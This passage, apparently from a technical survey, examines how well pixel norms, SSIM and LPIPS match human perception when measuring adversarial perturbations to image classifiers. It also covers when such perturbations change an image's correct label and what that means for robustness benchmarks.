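- 288 values, chosen as red values at random pixels, red values around the eyes, all three colours of 96 random pixels, or all three colours of a small rectangle in the centre;
- all three colours of a 101-by-101 square in the centre;
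- every value in the picture;
- the patterns that two standard attacks produced against Inception V3, an ImageNet network.

Except for the two attack patterns, each perturbation raised the selected values that were below 128 and lowered the other selected values. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time, could go back to compare, and submitted the picture when they first noticed a difference. They could give up if they still saw no difference at 128 levels. Four extra trials switched suddenly to a very noisy picture at step 20 to catch participants who were clicking through without paying attention. The analysis covers only the 42 of 68 participants who stopped between steps 18 and 22 on all four of these trials.

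The clearest result came from the cat picture. The median participant noticed the change at 62 levels when the 288 red values were scattered at random, and at 37 when they were around the eyes. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the thresholds had the same distribution (p = 9.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>). At 50 levels, the median participant sees only the change around the eyes, but the two perturbations are equal in every *p*-norm because these norms take no account of where in the picture a change falls.

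These distance measures also ignore colour. On the panda image, changes to 288 scattered red values became noticeable at a median of 57.5 brightness levels, while changes to all three colours in 96 pixels, also 288 values, became noticeable at a median of 31. Converting the panda medians to several norms shows how poorly each norm matches human judgement. Sizes are in brightness levels.

| Just noticeable change to the panda | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ3 | ℓ∞ |
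|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 red values, scattered | 16,560 | 976 | 380 | 57.5 |
| all colours of 96 pixels, scattered | 8,928 | 526 | 205 | 31 |
| all colours of a 101 × 101 square | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 | 6 |
| every value in the picture | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 | 9.5 |
| largest divided by smallest | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 9.6 |

If a norm matched human perception, all the entries in its column would be equal. The ℓ3 column comes closest, and Sen and colleagues also found that the ℓ3 norm varied least over their whole set of answers. But even under this norm, one just-noticeable change to the panda is more than three times the size of another.

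People noticed a change to the square alone at 6 levels, but needed 9.5 levels to notice a change to the whole picture. Changing every value by a given number of levels includes changing the square by that number, so the whole-picture change is at least as large under any norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's outline makes it easier to notice. The pattern of the change also matters. One of the attack patterns became noticeable on the panda at an ℓ1 size of 1,068,581, which is about 4 levels per value. A uniform limit of 8/255 would allow twice that, but not the 9.5 levels at which people noticed the smoother change to the whole picture.

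I would not read much into the exponent of 3, because the fit depends on which ten perturbations were used, is based on three photographs, and leaves out the trials where people gave up.

 The exact value would probably shift with other pictures and patterns. The result about the cat's eyes does not depend on that choice.

### Equal distances and different answers

Sharif and colleagues tested whether people still recognised pictures after perturbations of the same size. They split 399 participants into separate groups, so nobody saw two versions of the same picture, and asked each person to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a further group saw pictures that were about as close to the originals as those examples but designed to mislead people too.

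| Pictures and size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For MNIST, a member of the team redrew the digits by hand in a photo editor. The other attacks used structural similarity (SSIM), a score for how alike two pictures look. For the CIFAR-10 pictures at an ℓ2 distance of 6, the attack on the network started from a picture at that distance with either a high or a low SSIM to the original. For the ℓ∞ pictures, the attack took repeated gradient steps, with an adjustment after each step to raise or lower the SSIM.

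The CIFAR-10 limits are large. An ℓ2 length of 6 is twelve times the usual limit, and an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues concede that smaller limits might rule out such pictures. Recognition is also a lenient test of similarity. The experiment still shows that two changes can be the same size under a norm when people easily recognise the image after one but not after the other.

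### Ratings across a wide range of damage

The norms did much better in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019). The study used six methods, at five strengths each, to attack twelve photographs. Eighteen people saw each of the 360 results beside its original, in a laboratory with controlled lighting, and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the average ratings. The left-hand column allows for a curved relationship, and the right-hand column uses only the rank order of the pictures.

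| Measure | Correlation after fitting a curve | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD, a hand-designed model of visible distortion | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR, peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM, structural similarity | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| ℓ2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| ℓ0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that ℓp norms are unsuitable for this purpose. The figures support this for ℓ∞ but not for ℓ2. PSNR is a logarithm of the average squared difference, so it ranks pictures of the same size in the same order as ℓ2, and both have a rank correlation of 0.958 with human judgement. PSNR's advantage over ℓ2 in the other column comes from the fitted curve. ℓ2 also has a slightly higher rank correlation than SSIM.

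This is compatible with the poor fit that Sen and colleagues found. The ratings cover everything from invisible noise to ruined pictures, and over that range almost any measure that grows with the amount of noise will correlate with annoyance. All six attacks also follow the network's gradient, so none of them produced anything like a square in the middle of a panda. The same norm can be wrong by a factor of nine when the patterns differ more and are near the threshold of visibility, which is where an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed works.

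### Structural similarity

SSIM compares small windows of two pictures, for instance 7 by 7 pixels. Let μ be a window's average brightness, σ its standard deviation, and σ<sub>*xy*</sub> the covariance between corresponding windows, which is large when they go up and down together. The score is a product of three factors, for brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}.$$

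SSIM gives identical windows a score of 1. The constants keep the fractions stable in windows that are almost black or almost uniform. SSIM's designers built in some assumptions about vision instead of training it on human judgements, and others then checked its scores against ratings of picture quality.

The formula allows for some contrast masking, which ℓp norms ignore. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels to a window, keep the average the same, and set the constants to zero. In a patch of clear sky with a standard deviation of 2, the score falls to 0.07. In a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 50, it stays at 0.98. (With realistic constants the sky scores higher than 0.07, but still well below the grass.)

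SSIM still compares each pixel with the one in the same place, so it handles shifts badly. Sharif and colleagues report a score of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly moved copy, but 0.89 between pictures of two different animals and 0.95 between two portraits that differed by a face swap between the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig. Adding uniform noise to the original animal and portrait gave scores of 0.77 and 0.87, so SSIM rates a noisy copy as less similar to the original than a picture of a different animal or a portrait with another person's face.

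### Distances computed by a neural network

Richard Zhang and others introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) in 2018. It compares what a neural network computes from two pictures rather than comparing their pixels directly.

1. Run both pictures through an image classifier such as AlexNet and record the output of every layer. Each layer gives a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each one.
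2. Scale the list at each position to length 1. A list (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (6, 8), so only the proportions between channels count.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that layers with large grids do not dominate, and join everything into one long list φ(*x*).
4. Take the ℓ2 distance between the two lists, $d(x_1, x_2) = \|\varphi(x_1) - \varphi(x_2)\|_2$.

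The original version also weights the channels, with weights fitted to human judgements. People saw a reference patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version more similar to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, give scores on the test set of these judgements. LPIPS with AlexNet scores 69.8%, ℓ2 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. No measure could reach 100%, because people often disagree about these patches. On the 12,227 cases where everyone chose the same version, LPIPS agrees with people 92.4% of the time, ℓ2 79.7% and SSIM 80.8%.

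These answers concern which of two distortions is worse, and many of the distortions are obvious. A measure can predict them well without having a fixed value at which changes become visible. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tested directly whether LPIPS predicts visibility. Participants saw an ImageNet photograph and an adversarial copy, in either order, for one second each with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether the two were the same. The study collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, from seven attacks at three strengths each. People called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

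The average LPIPS distance for each attack, computed using AlexNet without the fitted weights, correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Even a network with random weights gave a better correlation than ℓ2. But the 0.94 is a correlation between averages. If an attack were obvious in half of its pictures and invisible in the rest, LPIPS could give all of them the same distance and still fit the average perfectly. The correlation supports using LPIPS to set comparable limits for different attacks, but it is weak evidence of whether people would notice the change in a particular photograph.

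Sen and colleagues judged deep features less favourably. On the macaw, just noticeable pictures with 288 scattered red values had a median feature distance of 1.8, while those made with one of the attacks had 13.6. Unlike LPIPS, their measure used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, without the scaling. Inception V3 was also the network under attack. An attack moves that network's features as far as possible for a given change in the picture, so a large feature distance is to be expected. The result is therefore stronger evidence against measuring an attack with the network it targets than against deep features in general.

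Training a network against attacks with an LPIPS limit also makes it more robust to other kinds of change. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues' best network trained this way correctly classified 27.8% of pictures under the worst of four attacks, compared with 1.0% for the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 4.0% for the one trained against ℓ2 attacks. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 71.6%, and an attack with an LPIPS limit of 0.5 reduced that to 9.8%.

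Changing to LPIPS, like changing the norm, cannot remove formal instability, because the distance varies continuously with the pixels. It changes which inputs count as unstable at a chosen perturbation size.

### Attacks on the measures themselves

A network that measures similarity can itself be misled by small changes to an image, the weakness it was supposed to help measure. Ghildyal and Liu showed this with the 12,227 unanimous cases. They slightly altered the distorted patch that everyone had judged closer to the reference, until the metric ranked the other patch as closer. Their main attack changed each colour value by at most 3.8 levels. The table covers the cases where the metric had at first agreed with people. DISTS is another deep metric, designed to tolerate small differences in texture.

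| Metric | Judgements overturned, up to 3.8 levels per value | Judgements overturned, one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG, a larger network | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

Choosing between two patches is a classification, so small perturbations will inevitably flip some choices when the two patches are nearly tied. These flips matter because they happen in cases where everyone chose the same patch.

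Ghildyal and Liu did not ask people to judge the altered patches. They relied on their own inspection and on the small average change, which was about 1.3 levels for LPIPS with AlexNet. This evidence is convincing for the main attack but less so for changes to single pixels. In the example they show, an average change of 1.38 levels over a 64-by-64 patch means that the altered pixel changed by about 88 levels in each colour, if all three changed equally, which a viewer might well notice.

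An attacker can change a metric's judgements without access to it, by using images made to attack another metric. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 warped patches to attack LPIPS with AlexNet, discarded any with visible changes, and tested the rest on other metrics. The warps alone reversed 4% of correct judgements by ℓ2 and 6% by LPIPS with VGG. Adding twenty steps of pixel noise raised these figures to 12% and 43%.

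When ε is defined with LPIPS, the attacks mean that some invisible changes lie outside the ball, so a classifier can pass the test and still fail on them. Ghildyal and Liu also ran the attack in reverse and made the less similar patch count as closer. Errors of that kind put visible changes inside the ball. An attack with an LPIPS limit searches the whole ball for whatever fools the classifier, so it may well find those changes.

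### Metrics that resist attack

One defence is to make the metric less sensitive to small changes. E-LPIPS averages the LPIPS distance over many randomly transformed copies of the two pictures, and ST-LPIPS alters the network so that it tolerates small shifts. The transferred attack with twenty steps of noise overturned only 13% of correct judgements by ST-LPIPS with AlexNet, but 33% of those by E-LPIPS. Direct attacks are harder to withstand. On a different collection of pictures, Ghildyal and Liu overturned 81.9% of correct judgements by ST-LPIPS, nearly as many as the 84.7% for ordinary LPIPS.

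A certificate gives a firmer answer. Suppose the features φ have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that they never move farther than the picture does under ℓ2. By the triangle inequality, adding a perturbation δ to a picture *y* then changes its distance from a reference *x* by at most the length of δ:

$$\big|\, d(x, y+\delta) - d(x, y) \,\big| \le \|\delta\|_2.$$

If one patch is at distance 0.3 from the reference and the other at 0.8, no perturbation of the closer patch smaller than 0.5 can reverse their order. In 2023, Ghazanfari and others proposed LipSim, a metric that uses networks with this property to certify its rankings.

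The certificate ends the regress by relying on ℓ2 again. It guarantees that changes with a small ℓ2 length have little effect on the metric, but it does not cover a one-pixel shift with an ℓ2 length of 20. Plain ℓ2 distance satisfies the same inequality, yet attacks still reversed 24% of its judgements, because the two patches were often nearly equally far from the reference. A useful certified metric needs a small constant in the inequality, a wide gap between the two patches' distances from the reference, and agreement with people about which patch is closer.

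Adversarial training is the less formal alternative. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), Croce and others apply it to CLIP, a network that learns from pictures paired with captions, and report that the resulting metrics are harder to attack and agree better with human judgements. If that holds up, improving robustness need not worsen the fit to perception, though it often lowers accuracy in classifiers. As with any robustness result based on attacks, there is no guarantee that the metrics would withstand a stronger attack.

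People can also replace the metric. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) used a search that generates small batches of candidate pictures and needs to know only which of them are closest to the original. A participant picks those, and the search generates the next batch around them. About ten rounds were enough to find a misclassified picture, and the method also worked on networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They report that different people make similar choices, which can differ from an ℓ1 ranking. The procedure ranks candidates but sets no threshold for a perceptible change, so even the closest candidate may look obviously altered. It is also far too slow for adversarial training, which needs a new attack on every training picture.

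### Measuring movement towards another class

All these measures are meant to predict what people see, but for many purposes it matters more whether a change brings the picture closer to having a different correct label. In 2025, Muthukumar and others proposed a measure of this called projected displacement. It rates a perturbation by how far it moves the picture in "unsafe" directions, along which a large enough change would alter the correct label. These directions are derived from the training data separately for each input.

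A simplified version shows the idea. For an input *x*, let *z* run over training examples of other classes, and measure what fraction of the way to *z* the perturbation *r* goes:

$$t(x, r) = \max_{z} \frac{\langle r,\, z - x\rangle}{\|z-x\|_2^2}.$$

In a three-pixel case, a dark picture has values (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) and the single bright example has values (0.7, 0.6, 0.6). The perturbation (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) moves the dark picture halfway to the bright one, so it scores 0.5. The perturbation (0.2, −0.1, 0) is larger under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but it scores only 0.17 because little of it points towards the bright example. Random noise on a photograph likewise scores close to zero because it points towards no other class in particular.

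Such a measure can allow heavy blur or noise while forbidding a small edit that turns one digit into another, so it cannot show whether anyone would notice a change. It also depends on the task. Repainting a car doesn't change the correct label for a classifier of vehicle types, but it does for one that sorts cars by colour. Gaps in the training data affect the measure too, because a class with no nearby examples contributes no nearby unsafe direction.

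### Combining measures

Each measure leaves out something that another one covers.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed values or pixels | how much each one changes |
| ℓ2 | total squared change | place, pattern and masking; overrates shifts |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | how many values change, and where |
| SSIM | brightness, contrast and structure in small windows | what the picture shows; overrates shifts |
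| LPIPS | features inside a network | changes to which that network is blind; overrates adversarial noise |
| certified deep metric | features that move no faster than the pixels | has no guarantee for changes with a large ℓ2 length |
| human ranking | order of similarity to the original | the size of the difference |
| projected displacement | movement towards other classes | visibility |

Combining several measures leaves some of these errors in place. A rule that accepts a picture as similar only if it passes both an ℓ2 test and an SSIM test still rejects the slightly moved horse, which fails both. If passing either test is enough, the rule accepts everything that either one wrongly accepts, including the portrait with the swapped face. Sharif and colleagues make this point in general terms. They also consider setting a separate threshold for every picture, but this would require either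 a reliable automatic method or a person's judgement each time. They recommend that researchers also test similarity on people until better measures exist.

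## When a perturbation is large enough to change the correct label

A robustness test at radius ε is valid only if every input within ε of the original has the same correct label. This holds only up to the label-preserving radius, the distance within which the correct label cannot change. On the line where the correct label switches from "low" to "high" at 0.5, the input 0.55 has a label-preserving radius of 0.05. A classifier that labels 0.55 correctly and passes the test there at ε = 0.1 must mislabel every input from 0.45 up to 0.5.

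A classifier that passes at a large radius also passes at every smaller one, so a larger ball always demands a more constant label. But once the ball extends past the label-preserving radius, a constant label is itself an error. The perfect classifier fails such a test, and a classifier that overlooks the change of class passes it. (The error-region definition avoids this problem, but it needs correct labels for the altered pictures.)

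### Pictures that change while the output stays the same

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for this failure, in which an input is altered so that its correct label changes but the classifier's output does not. Such an example exploits a classifier's lack of sensitivity to relevant changes, whereas an ordinary adversarial example exploits its oversensitivity to irrelevant ones.

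Jacobsen and colleagues built such examples with an invertible network, which turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers and can recover the picture exactly from that list. For ImageNet, a thousand of the numbers serve as the scores for the thousand labels, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores of one picture with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the scores of the first. The network was about as accurate on ImageNet as VGG19, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A gradient search produced the same kind of failure in ResNet152, an ordinary network.

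These changes had no size limit. If only the final label matters, the attack is then trivial, since one can replace an 8 with any 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) therefore looked at changes inside the ε-ball. One of its examples is an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white, so this classifier withstands large ℓ∞ perturbations. But people can easily see a stroke drawn at brightness 0.49 on a black background, which the classifier turns black before assigning a label.

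Another example uses points in 500 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere a point is on, but it calculates the point's length from only 490 of the coordinates. It is still almost 100% accurate on ordinary test points. An attacker can keep a point on the outer sphere but shift part of its length into the ten unused coordinates, so that the classifier places it on the inner sphere. An attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by adding length in the unused coordinates, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Ordinary attacks, like the first, succeed only on the outer sphere, and invariance-based attacks, like the second, succeed only on the inner one, so testing with one kind misses the errors that the other would find.

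### Digits that become other digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to find the smallest perturbation that turns a picture into one of another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\, \|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\} \,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the label that people give, *y* is the label of the original *x*, and ⊥ means that the picture shows no recognisable class. Smudging a digit until nobody can read it doesn't count as changing its label. The label-preserving radius can be smaller than ε*(*x*) if we treat an unreadable picture as having lost its correct label.

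For the ℓ0 norm, the number of changed pixels, they built the perturbations as follows.

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training digits with other labels.
2. Rotate those digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and also shear and resize them. Keep the version that is closest to the 8.
3. Mark the pixels where the two pictures differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
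4. Copy different combinations of clusters into the 8, and use a generative model to pick the result that looks most like a genuine digit of the new class.

Leaving out unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. The ℓ∞ method takes a target that resembles the original (a 1 becomes a 7 or a 4), aligns it with the original, and moves each pixel of the original towards it by at most ε. Neither method uses the classifier that the picture is meant to fool.

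Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The last two columns of the table show how often two networks gave the new label, counting only digits whose most common human label had changed.

| Automated attack | Digits that people relabelled | Undefended network agrees | Network trained against ℓ∞ 0.3 agrees |
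|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 of 784 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The percentages at ℓ∞ 0.3 come from only about twenty digits. Still, every robust network in the study did worse than the undefended one on each kind of attack. A member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. People relabelled 26% of these at ℓ∞ 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. The automated method therefore missed many changes of class at 0.4, and its failures are weak evidence of how large the label-preserving radius is.

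One network in the study had a proven (certified) accuracy of 87% on MNIST at ℓ∞ 0.4. On all 100 automatically generated pictures at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with people on 12%. A classifier that always gave the original label would score about the same, because people gave a different label to 37% of the automatically generated pictures and 88% of the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees a constant label on balls that contain pictures of other digits.

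### The trade-off and its assumptions

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that robustness in a ball cannot prevent both kinds of failure, whatever the radius. In their argument, a distance is "aligned" with the correct labels if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of a different class. Suppose a distance is not aligned. Then for some picture *x*, the nearest picture of another class, *x*₂, is closer than some picture *x*₁ of the same class.

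- If ε is smaller than ε*(*x*), the ball around *x* does not reach *x*₁. A classifier can pass the test and still mislabel *x*₁.
- If ε is larger than ε*(*x*), the ball contains *x*₂. A classifier can pass only by giving *x*₂ the wrong label.

A classifier that passes the ball test can still make an error if the radius is small, and must make one if the radius is large. The argument therefore shows that no choice of ε makes the test a guarantee against both failures, but a classifier can avoid both. On the line with the true switch at 0.5, for example, ordinary distance is not aligned with the labels, because 0.45 is closer to 0.55 than to 0. Yet the classifier that switches at 0.5 labels every input correctly.

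Constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a distance, one could store a single example of each class and label any new picture correctly by finding the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between pictures of the same class and 1 between pictures of different classes.

The experiments suggest a stronger trade-off than the argument does. Networks trained with a larger ε agreed less often with people on the relabelled digits, and even those trained with ε below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended network. Few digits are likely to change class within 0.1, so training can have this effect without teaching the network wrong labels. Rotating and shifting the digits during training increased agreement with people, but networks trained with large ε still did worse than the undefended network.

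A network can be too robust and still score well on new test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple model. One number, which is −0.5 or 0.5, determines the correct label by its sign. A second number, which is −1 or 1, does not determine the label, but in the collected data it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate on this data and keeps its label under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.99. But a perturbation just over 0.5 can flip the sign of the first number, which changes the correct label. In MNIST, they suggest, the count of bright pixels is like the second number, since it predicts the digit 8 fairly well and changes little under perturbations of 0.4.

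### Distances between classes in standard datasets

If classes lay closer together than twice the usual ε, no classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether classes are this close by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training picture to the nearest one with a different label. They call data *r*-separated if pictures of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart. The table converts their smallest distances to brightness levels, and the last column gives the largest *r* for which each training set is *r*-separated.

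| Dataset | Usual ε, as they give it | Smallest distance between classes | Largest *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26 levels | 188 levels | 94 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 54 levels | 27 levels |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8 levels | 24 levels | 12 levels |
| Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes) | 1.3 levels | 46 levels | 23 levels |

For SVHN, they first removed three of 73,257 images, including two copies of the same image with different labels. Restricted ImageNet also contains a few duplicates and very noisy images.

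They then proved that any *r*-separated data has a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, which labels each input by the nearest class. If *x* belongs to one class and *x'* is within *r* of *x*, then *x'* is at most *r* from that class and, by the triangle inequality, at least *r* from every other class. The nearest class therefore stays the same, apart from possible ties when *x'* is exactly *r* from *x*. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust training usually lowers accuracy because of flaws in current methods, not because of an inherent trade-off.

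Tramèr and colleagues changed the class of a fifth of their digits with perturbations of 0.3, even though MNIST's classes are 0.737 apart, more than twice that distance. Both results can hold because 0.737 is the distance between collected images, and the altered digits lie between those images.

Suppose a dataset on the line contains 0.1 and 0.2, labelled "low", and 0.8 and 0.9, labelled "high". The classes are 0.6 apart, so a classifier that switches at 0.5 labels all four inputs correctly and is robust at each of them up to a radius of 0.3. But if the true switch is at 0.25, the label-preserving radius at the input 0.2 is only 0.05, and the classifier mislabels every input between 0.25 and 0.5, which can't be detected from the four samples.

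Yang and colleagues note that they measured samples rather than the whole distribution, and they expect images close to another class to be too rare to appear in the test sets. Collecting more data might not add such images. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite collection of such digits would not include their altered ones. The separation result supports high robust accuracy as measured on the test set with the original labels, but it does not show that those labels remain correct throughout the balls.

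A large ℓ∞ distance between classes is also weak evidence that each class forms a compact cluster, because a single very different colour value can produce it. Two photographs of dogs can easily be as far apart as a dog and a boat. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are separated, a picture may be closer to another class than to other pictures of its own. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) finds that networks trained on variants of MNIST with the same distances between classes reach different robust accuracies.

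### When people mislabel the attacked pictures

Small pixel changes can also change the correct label of a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size left the goldfinch clearly visible. They also cite work in which a pattern within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print. These examples don't show how often the standard attack at 8/255 changes the correct label on CIFAR-10.

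Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, came to that question by asking how far larger networks and more data could take adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted formulas to the results. For ideal synthetic data, one of these is

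$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training pictures. However large *N* and *D* become, the loss cannot fall below *E*, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% under attack. They estimate that reaching this accuracy would take around 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. Their largest training run used a little over 10<sup>21</sup>, so the estimate extrapolates by almost nine orders of magnitude and could be far off.

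Their best network labelled 93.68% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, which implies about 64% on the 2,629.

The team judged 727 of these pictures "invalid", meaning that too few of the four labellers recognised the original class. In 39% of these, the network predicted the same wrong class that most labellers chose, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. The rest showed nothing clear. On this evidence, about 7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures can lose their correct label within 8 levels, although the dataset's classes are 54 levels apart. Counting only the valid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71%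 to 79.49%.

The estimate of the human ceiling is weak because it comes from only three labellers, all from the same research team. They were also 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures before any attack. Some of the missing ten points therefore come from pictures that were already hard before the attack. However, the attack was designed to mislead the network, so one designed to mislead people might lower their accuracy further. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted limit of about 90% may be partly luck.

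Which pictures are invalid also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and others in which adversarial images misled people more often when the attacked network was robust. To fool such a network, an attack often has to change what the picture shows. As networks improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may be on pictures whose original label no longer fits.

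A perturbation can also make a picture unreadable, so that no ordinary label is right for it. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for large, visible changes that leave a network's label and confidence intact. At an ℓ2 distance of about 16 on CIFAR-10, the attacked network still gave every picture its original label, while an independently trained network recognised only 48.5% of them. The direct evidence about people comes from a pilot with five participants. Adversarial training did not prevent these failures. A classifier that can abstain ought to do so on unreadable pictures, but a test that rewards the original label penalises it for abstaining.

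### Current scores and their dependence on ε

The best score for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in Bunzel's collection is 75.28%, only 1.57 points above the result of Bartoldson and colleagues. The network, a WideResNet with an added method called MeanSparse, labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. If people label about 90% of attacked pictures correctly, the network is about 15 points below human accuracy, though it is about 25 points below a perfect score. The comparison with people is rough, because an attack on this network would produce different pictures from the ones people labeled.

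For ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255, and the 30 networks that Bunzel collected average 46.69%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested a group of ImageNet networks with AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 pictures. One network scored 53.6% under attack and 75.0% on unaltered pictures. Other ImageNet networks may score higher under attack, since the comparison leaves out some from the leaderboard.

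Each row of the table is one MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained. The scores count the original label as correct, and each score means little without its ε.

| ε in training | Accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3 | At ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The networks in the last two rows perform almost equally at a limit of 0.3, but the last one does 83 points better at 0.4. People relabelled 88% of the handmade digits at that limit, so much of this advantage may come from keeping labels that are no longer correct.

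Accuracy falls just as steeply for networks without a defence. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that one ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 77.6% on unaltered pictures to 55.4%, 24.6%, 10.2% and 1.0% at four attack radii.

Accuracy falls more slowly as the perturbation limit rises if the network is retrained for each limit. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a fast adversarial training method reached 76.14% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 42.43% at 8/255 and 32.13% at 12/255. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 89.02% to 79.81% and 71.12%, so these figures must come from separately trained networks.

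### Radii that vary by input

If inputs have different label-preserving radii, a single ε will be too large for some or too small for others. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four points in the plane. On the left, a point of one class lies 0.2 below a point of the other class. On the right, the two points are 1.1 apart. A shared radius therefore cannot exceed 0.1, and a flat boundary halfway between the left-hand points stays at least that far from all four points. But that boundary passes within 0.1 of the lower point on the right, where a different boundary could stay 0.55 away.

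Choosing a radius slightly too large can do more harm than choosing one too small. Suppose half of all inputs are at 0.4 with the label "low" and half are at 0.6 with the label "high". At ε = 0.1, a classifier that switches at 0.5 is correct and robust on almost all of both balls. At ε = 0.11, the balls overlap, so no classifier can be correct throughout both. The lowest possible robust error rises to 1/2, which a classifier that always outputs "low" achieves.

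To find a safe common radius, Chowdhury and Urner define the margin rate Φ(*r*) of a dataset's underlying distribution as the share of inputs that lie within *r* of an ideal classifier's decision boundary. The ideal classifier makes as few errors as possible and assigns every region where no inputs occur to the nearest class. If Φ(*r*) is at most 1%, the classifier with the lowest robust error at radius *r* has an ordinary error rate at most one percentage point higher than the ideal classifier's.

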